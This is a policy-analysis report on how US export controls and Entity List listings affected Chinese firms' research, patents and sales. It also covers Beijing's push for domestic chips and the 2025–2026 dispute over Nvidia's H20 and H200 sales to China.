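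Cao and colleagues also found that the most inventive tenth of firms in each industry lost less, as did firms in fields where China was already close to the United States. Unlisted Chinese firms in the same fields as listed ones also filed slightly fewer patents, as did firms in fields that build on those technologies. But firms in fields that the restricted fields build on filed slightly more.

Patent counts depend on where firms file. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that Chinese applications at the US patent office fell by 9% to 40% compared with those at the European and international offices. A company that has lost its American market has less reason to pay for American patents, even if it invents as much as before. Cao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it.

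*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studied manufacturers that trade on China's stock markets. According to Hayakawa and Yang, it found that sanctioned firms increased their research spending relative to their size, but that their number of patents changed little or not at all. Hayakawa and Yang also summarise studies by Anwar and colleagues, covering 1997 to 2021, and by Shen and colleagues, covering 2007 to 2020, which found that sanctioned firms increased their relative research spending or their patents.

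Hayakawa and Yang tested whether sanctioned firms' research intensity, the ratio of research spending to assets, rose only because the firms got smaller. For example, a firm that has assets of 1,000 million yuan and spends 50 million on research has an intensity of 5%. If its assets fall to 940 million and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises to 5.3%. Hayakawa and Yang therefore measured research spending and assets separately for manufacturers and software companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2015 to 2022. Compared with similar firms that were not sanctioned, sanctioned firms had about 6% fewer assets in the year they were sanctioned, but their research spending did not change significantly.

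This is a useful correction, but the estimate is imprecise. In the matched comparison, the data are consistent with anything from a 12% fall in research spending to a 3% rise. With the study's alternative method, the range runs from an 18% fall to a 20% rise, and the fall in assets disappears. The study follows firms for only one year after the year of listing, which is too short for most new research programmes to get going. It also treats all companies in a listed group as sanctioned, including subsidiaries that could still buy American goods, which probably makes the effect look smaller.

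Hayakawa and Yang did find that government subsidies to listed firms rose in the year of listing. They put the rise at around 23%, but that figure is again in log points, and their two estimates convert to 25% and 29%. By the next year the increase was no longer significant. The extra subsidies went mainly to firms that faced a presumption of denial. Firms whose licences BIS reviewed case by case built up their inventories by about 15%, probably because they could still buy but expected the rules to tighten.

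**Firms affected by an older, narrower rule did much more research.** In June 2007, BIS restricted sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses when the seller knew they were for military use. It had proposed controls on 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a natural experiment, comparing Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the ones BIS dropped.

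Imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and total imports of them fell by 55.4%, so other countries replaced only part of the loss. The affected firms then raised their research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents. Their sales fell by only 3.4%. Patents rose in both restricted and unrelated technologies, and private companies accounted for most of the increase.

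Chinese companies that supplied the restricted goods to these firms increased their patents in the same technologies by 361%. The percentage is large because they started with very few patents, about two a year for every hundred suppliers, and rose to about nine. Liu and colleagues had to identify the suppliers from tax records that begin in 2014, seven years after the rule, so some suppliers may have entered the business because of the rule.

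The rise in research spending is less certain than the rise in patents. It lost statistical significance when the researchers matched affected and unaffected firms more closely, but it held up under another method that allows the two groups to follow different trends.

### Why the results on research differ

The table sets out what each study compared.

| Study | Firms | Years | Measure | Result |
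|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | firms with patents, listed 2013–2019 | 2006–2021 | invention patents | 9.9% fewer |
| Hu and colleagues | stock-market manufacturers | 2013–2022 | research intensity | higher |
| Hayakawa and Yang | stock-market manufacturers and software firms | 2015–2022 | research spending | no significant change |
| Liu and colleagues | importers of restricted goods | 2000–2013 | research spending and patents | 49.1% and 41.3% higher |

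Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Research intensity can rise because a firm shrinks, and the MITRE results suggest that listed firms shrink a lot. If a firm's assets fell by 30% and its research budget stayed the same, its research intensity would rise by 43%. Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents, which must meet a higher standard, while Liu and colleagues also counted utility models, a simpler kind of patent that Chinese firms file in large numbers. A firm that has lost its American partners could file fewer invention patents and more utility models for small improvements.

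The restrictions were also very different. The 2007 rule cut firms off from a few products, but they could still buy everything else and lost hardly any sales, so they had both a reason to develop replacements and the money to do it. An Entity List entry covers almost everything American and can cut a firm's revenue nearly in half, which leaves much less money for research. The 2007 results are therefore a better guide to controls on particular items, such as AI chips, than to listings. Even for AI chips, they are a weak guide because an AI accelerator is far harder to replace than most of the goods on the 2007 list.

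How long a study follows firms also affects what it finds. New research takes years to produce patents, but losing an American partner interrupts work at once, so studies that end soon after the listing will tend to find a fall in patents. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the rule and found that the increase in patents lasted. Similarly, the MITRE study found that intangible assets partly recovered four to five years after listing.

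Subsidies can keep research going when sales fall, but some firms get much more than others. Publicly traded companies are usually larger and better connected than the average firm on the Entity List, so studies of them probably capture the firms that got the most help. Groups can also move research out of the listed company. Albertson and colleagues report that He and Lyu found that innovation increased at companies in the same group as a listed firm. Counting only the listed firm's patents would show a loss even if the group's total had not changed.

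Listing seems to interrupt research that relied on American partners, but most listed firms seem to protect the rest of their research budget for at least a year or two. The evidence that listing makes the average firm spend more yuan on research is weak. Huawei was probably an exception, as its research spending rose by 59% between 2018 and 2022, according to figures in Hayakawa and Yang.

### What the studies imply about the speed of recovery

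Different parts of a sanctioned firm's business recover at different speeds. Subsidies and stockpiles help in the first year. Within three years, firms have found enough new suppliers to have about as many as before. Patenting may take four years or more to recover, and firms that depended on American co-inventors are likely to take longest.

Sales recover most slowly, if at all. In the MITRE study, the gap between listed and unlisted firms was still widening after five years. A listed firm's own revenue need not have kept falling, since its market may have been growing. On the lower estimate of the loss, a listed firm's revenue after five years is 44% of what it would have been, so it would be back at its old level only if similar unlisted firms had grown by about 18% a year. On the higher estimate, they would have had to grow by about 41% a year. Few industries grow that fast, so the average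 listed firm probably had not regained its old sales after five years.

The same arithmetic shows how unusual the best-known firms are. iFlytek's sales in 2025 were 2.7 times their 2019 level. If it had suffered the average five-year loss, its 2025 sales without the listing would have been about 6.1 times their 2019 level, requiring growth of about 35% a year for six years. iFlytek much more likely lost far less than the average firm. This is consistent with the World Bank finding that the strongest innovators suffered least, although iFlytek also had Huawei's help and steady government customers.

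None of these studies measures whether a firm's products caught up with its rivals' products. Patents and research budgets are only loosely related to this, because a chip designer can file more patents every year and still fall further behind Nvidia. Albertson and colleagues say their results do not cover controls on particular items, such as those on AI chips since 2022, which also affect unlisted firms. Five years of accounts for the many firms that BIS listed in 2023 and 2024 will not be available until at least 2028.

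## Beijing's push for domestic products, and whether US restrictions strengthened it

The Chinese government has pushed both listed and unlisted firms towards domestic technology for years, so economists can't detect the effect of that push by comparing the two groups. The government invests in chipmakers, favours domestic products in state purchasing, tells technology companies what not to buy and decides which foreign chips may enter the country. Some of this started well before the US restrictions of 2018. Officials, analysts and chip companies disagree about whether those restrictions sped up the rest, and about what selling China more chips would do now.

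### Chip funds

China first made semiconductors a national priority in 1956, as VerWey (2019) recounts in *Chinese Semiconductor Industrial Policy*. For decades the plans achieved little. By 1985 state-owned factories had imported 24 second-hand production lines, and only one factory met its targets. A 1990s project took eight years to get from idea to production, and by then its chips were out of date. The chipmaker SMIC, founded in 2000, did much better, with tax breaks, loans from state banks and engineers who had worked abroad.

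The current policy began in June 2014. The government wanted Chinese production to cover half of the country's chip use by 2020, according to King & Spalding's *China Aggressively Targets Support for its Domestic Semiconductor Industry* (2016). The Made in China 2025 industrial plan then raised the target to 70% by the end of 2025. CSIS puts the actual share in 2025 at about 30%, after an estimated $150 billion of public money. If a 2018 estimate cited by VerWey is right, foreign companies were supplying roughly 90% of China's chips, so the domestic share has still increased a lot.

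Much of the central government's chip funding goes through the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys stakes in chip companies. Its investors include the finance ministry, state banks and the state tobacco company. The fund raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development* (Lim, 2024). The 2024 round, the first since the US chip controls of 2022, was about as large as the other two combined. But China's economy roughly doubled between 2014 and 2024, so as a share of the economy, the latest round was only about a fifth larger than the first. Local governments have their own chip funds, which by 2017 had raised about four times as much as the national one.

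State funding for chipmakers has had mixed results. SMIC and the memory maker YMTC both received some and became important suppliers. Wuhan Hongxin, a foundry backed by the Wuhan government, shut down in 2021 after three years without selling a chip. In 2022 Beijing's anti-corruption agency began investigating the head of the Big Fund.

### Rules on what the state buys

In September 2014 the banking regulator and three other government departments told Chinese banks to use "secure and controllable" technology, according to the law firm King & Wood Mallesons. The share of such technology was to reach 15% in 2015 and at least 75% in 2019, according to Mondaq's *International IT Companies Face Continuing Headwinds in China*. By January 2015 the government had also barred Windows 8.1 from government purchases over security concerns, China Daily reported. Beijing was already trying to replace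 American software in government offices and banks more than three years before the ZTE ban.

Beijing did not always follow through. In April 2015 regulators suspended the detailed rules for banks and asked for more comments, according to USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended*. The suspension did not cover the September order with the 75% goal.

In 2024, China's industry ministry reportedly told telecoms operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, CSIS says. Since January 1, 2026, domestic products have also had a 20% price advantage in competitive government purchasing, according to China Briefing's *New Procurement Rules Favor "Made in China"*. Officials compare bids as if domestic products cost 20% less, so they treat a domestic bid of 125 yuan as equal to a foreign bid of 100. Products qualify if they are made or substantially transformed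 in China, so foreign companies with Chinese factories may benefit too.

A 25% margin is large enough to decide many purchases of printers or office software, but much too small for AI accelerators, where Nvidia's lead over Huawei in arithmetic per dollar is far larger. Beijing has used bans for these chips. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* cites a Reuters report that officials told new state-funded data centres in November 2025 to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on the others case by case. Since most Chinese data centres have had some state funding, the ban could affect much of the market, though Reuters' sources did not know whether it applied everywhere in China.

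### The H20 in 2025

State purchasing rules don't apply to private technology companies, so Beijing has pressured them directly. The first large case involved the H20, a slow chip Nvidia designed for China.

Chinese companies spent more than $16 billion on Nvidia's H20 chips in the first three months of 2025, according to *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025). Nvidia's revenue from China and Hong Kong had averaged about $4.3 billion a quarter over the previous year. Some of the increase was probably hoarding by buyers who expected another US restriction, which came in April.

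In the summer of 2025, Washington agreed to license the H20 again, and in August it announced it would take 15% of the revenue. Beijing then began urging companies to avoid the chip. The industry ministry asked large buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to explain why they had chosen it over Chinese products, and state media called it unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. From about August, Beijing was in effect blocking sales, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia’s H200 Chips*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to zero. Beijing's decision therefore caused Nvidia's final loss of H20 sales, after Washington had reopened the market.

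### The H200 in 2026

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government requires Nvidia to ship the chips from TSMC in Taiwan to the United States for testing, and collects a 25% tariff before they go on to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The tariff on a $27,000 chip is $6,750. The January 2026 rule that capped these sales at half the American volume also barred exports that would reduce the supply of chips to Americans, according to Financial Express (2026).

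At emergency meetings in December, Chinese officials discussed making companies buy a set number of Chinese chips with each H200, Reuters reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). In January, the week Washington published its rule, Chinese officials told customs agents that the H200 was not permitted to enter the country. They also called in technology companies and told them not to buy it unless necessary. By then Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s, and Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. Reuters' sources were not told whether the measure was permanent.

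Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told several companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, and should use Chinese chips for inference. The first chips arrived in August. The US licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That arrangement would have let Chinese companies use the chips while reserving most of the domestic market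 for Chinese suppliers.

In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Nvidia reported on November 17 that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Licensed sales in the quarter before were below $1 billion. The $2.4 billion covers all Hopper chips, including the H200. At $27,000 each, it would buy about 89,000 chips, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would cost $16 billion. Nvidia therefore can't have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sales to China in those two quarters, unless it sold them far more cheaply. They may still belong to Nvidia or to distributors, but nobody has said publicly who owns them.

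On the same day, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether shipments would resume. The Straits Times noted that Huang, the most vocal advocate of selling to China, had lost his post the week before, and that Nvidia's board was setting up a committee on national security and export controls. The US rule on remote access had come out a day before Kress's statement. Beijing's import limits are another possible reason. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), said China had largely refused the chips before Nvidia stopped sending them. But Nvidia had just had its best quarter of licensed sales, so a complete lack of buyers can't explain the halt.

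### The argument for selling

Huang told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He argued that Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, so if Nvidia can't sell to them, Huawei gets the revenue to pay for its next chip and Chinese developers learn to write for CANN instead of CUDA. Their code then makes Ascend chips easier for other customers to use. Huang had a commercial interest in arguing this, since China once accounted for 20% to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue.

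Some people in government came to agree. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, argued that selling such chips would discourage Chinese competitors from trying harder to catch up. US officials seem to have compromised by allowing sales of the H200 but not of the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. They hoped to slow China's drive for its own chips without giving up the American lead.

CSIS researchers, who don't sell chips, argue that Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, but the companies resisted because foreign ones were better. They say the US controls gave the companies their own reason to switch, because a supplier that might be cut off next year is a risk even if its product is better today. Chinese chipmakers then gained customers who would test their products and help plan the next ones. Linghao Bao, an analyst at the research firm Trivium China,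 made the same point to Lim in 2024.

### The argument for restricting

Supporters of the controls say that Beijing decided to replace American chips long before 2022 and will keep trying whatever sales Washington allows. They also say that China can't make enough chips to meet its own demand. Their main evidence is Chris McGuire's estimates, which put Huawei's output at a few percent of Nvidia's. If Chinese factories are selling everything they produce, each Nvidia chip that enters China adds to the country's computing power and takes no sale away from Huawei. Chinese laboratories could use the added computing power to train more models and serve more customers, and supporters worry that the Chinese military would benefit too.

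On this view, selling H200s to China does very little for the United States. Beijing could let in the chips its developers need for training, reserve inference for Huawei's chips and keep subsidising substitutes. Under the proposal to make companies buy Chinese chips with each H200, Nvidia's sales would even have increased sales of Chinese chips.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether Chinese companies would buy fewer domestic chips if they could buy Nvidia's, and whether Beijing would let them.

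### What came first

The Big Fund, the 75% target for banks and Made in China 2025 all predate the ZTE ban, so supporters of controls are right that US restrictions can't have started the drive for self-reliance. But the United States may still have influenced it. Chinese planners in 2014 and 2015 seem to have acted partly because they feared that foreign governments would soon close off their access to chip technology, according to DigiChina's *Chips for China I*, a Stanford University analysis.

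Chinese research also became more independent well before the chip controls. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier papers containing them. Papers from China accounted for 1% of these matches in 2000 and 26% in 2025, while the American share fell from 32% to 17%. China overtook the United States in 2021, a year before the chip controls. The method doesn't measure dependence on equipment, so a memory chip patent can draw entirely on Chinese research even if the chip is made on American machines.

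But Chinese companies did not change what they bought until later. Despite state support since 2014, Chinese toolmakers had made little progress in their home market by 2021, but they more than doubled their share after the controls. Huawei's share of AI chips also grew after 2022. This pattern fits the CSIS account quite well. Beijing had wanted companies to switch to domestic products for years, and they began to cooperate once they could no longer rely on American suppliers.

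### What Chinese buyers chose

Chinese companies have had several chances to buy Nvidia chips legally since the controls began, and each time they ordered far more than they got. The figures for the RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that needs no US licence, come from a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*.

| Chip | Period | Chinese purchases or orders | What then limited supply |
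|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | January to March 2025 | more than $16 billion | US licence requirement, then Beijing's pressure |
| H200 | by January 2026 | more than 2 million chips, or $54 billion at $27,000 each | Beijing's import limits |
| RTX PRO 5500 | by October 2026 | more than 6 million cards, half of them for three companies | Nvidia's production |

Orders exaggerate demand when buyers expect rationing. Nvidia told some partners that they might get only 5% to 10% of the RTX cards they had asked for, and a customer who expects to get a tenth of its order has good reason to ask for ten times what it needs. Prices are harder to inflate, and by the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is around $112,000 per chip, including a share of the rest of the server, or four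 times the official price of the chip alone.

The RTX orders are especially good evidence that Chinese chips haven't yet won the home market. Buyers want the cards mainly for inference, the job that Huawei's chips do best and that Beijing wants to reserve for Chinese suppliers. Some buyers are probably just short of chips of any kind, though, since Huawei can't fill its orders either. Tencent told investors in November that a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could now run its more efficient models. Tencent and Alibaba are relying on Chinese chips to grow their cloud businesses, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026).

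These purchases support part of Huang's argument, because companies that can get Nvidia's chips still want them, and a Chinese supplier would face much stiffer competition if those chips were freely available. In 2026, though, few of those sales would have come at Huawei's expense. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the total computing power that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce this year. Letting them in would mostly have given China more computing power, as supporters of controls say. It might also have forced Huawei to lower its prices, leaving it less money to develop its next chip.

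Beijing turned away most of the H200 chips anyway. Chinese companies were paying several times the official price to get this computing power, so the refusal suggests that Beijing puts a high value on reserving the market for domestic chips. This weakens both arguments somewhat, since selling the H200 neither won back the Chinese market for Nvidia nor added much to China's computing power.

Beijing might not have behaved this way without the controls. Before 2022 Nvidia had close to a monopoly in China, and the government did little to stop it. By 2025 Washington had banned the A100, the H800 and the H20 in turn, and Beijing had Huawei's chips as an alternative. Either could explain the change. In January Reva Goujon of the Rhodium Group offered a third explanation, that Beijing was holding out for bigger concessions on technology controls.

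### The gap between Chinese and American models

If the controls keep China short of computing power, Chinese models should be worse than they would otherwise have been. In 2026 they were behind the best American models. Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, completed the British and American governments' simulated network attack far less often than the leading American models did. But a model that can complete the attack at all is not far behind, and critics can cite this as a sign that the controls have failed.

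The gap is hard to interpret because Chinese developers were not limited to Chinese chips. Researchers recently reported numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models that suggest training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from sale to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Developers could also rent such chips abroad. The 2026 gap therefore arose under leaky controls, and stricter ones might have widened it.

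Meituan says it trained its LongCat model on Chinese chips, so LongCat gives a rough idea of what a developer can do without Nvidia. It is well behind both Moonshot's Kimi K3 and the best American models. Some of that gap probably comes from experience, since Meituan is a delivery company and Moonshot specialises in AI models.

Chinese developers may also have learned to use chips better because of shortages. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less computing, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of their weights. Any such gain would narrow the gap, and developers would keep it even if they could buy Nvidia's chips again.

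### Why no clean comparison exists

The effect of the October 2022 controls is hard to measure because they applied to all of China at once. No group of Chinese AI developers could still buy Nvidia's best chips and serve as a comparison for the rest. ChatGPT also came out less than two months later and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips, so Huawei would probably have sold many more accelerators in the following years even without the controls.

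Jin and colleagues counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to modify them in short periods around US policy announcements. Projects associated with China each gained about 0.143 extra copies a week, or one every seven weeks, compared with 0.012 for American projects. The timing fits the idea that restrictions push Chinese developers towards software that nobody can withdraw. But interest in language models was also growing quickly in China in those years, and the researchers present the result as an association, not proof of cause.

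The US controls were aimed mainly at advanced chips, so older chips offer another partial comparison. According to CSIS, China's capacity to make older chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025 and reached about half of the world's total. Chinese industrial policy can evidently build a large industry without a ban. The controls still had some influence, since CSIS says some Chinese buyers switched to domestic suppliers of older chips because they feared the controls would spread.

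Both governments have also kept changing their rules, often within weeks of each other. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell after Washington restricted its chips, after Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, and again after Beijing held back the H200. Market share alone can't show how much each decision contributed. Many of Beijing's instructions are unwritten and known to outsiders only through anonymous sources, so even their dates are uncertain.

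US restrictions also affect Chinese AI at different speeds. A chip shortage can delay a model within months, while a domestic chip industry takes a decade or more to build. In The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said he expected the November 2026 rule on remote access to slow the development of Tencent's next model in the near term and speed up the development of Chinese chips over the longer run. The longer someone expects the competition in AI to last, the more they will care about the chips rather than the delay.
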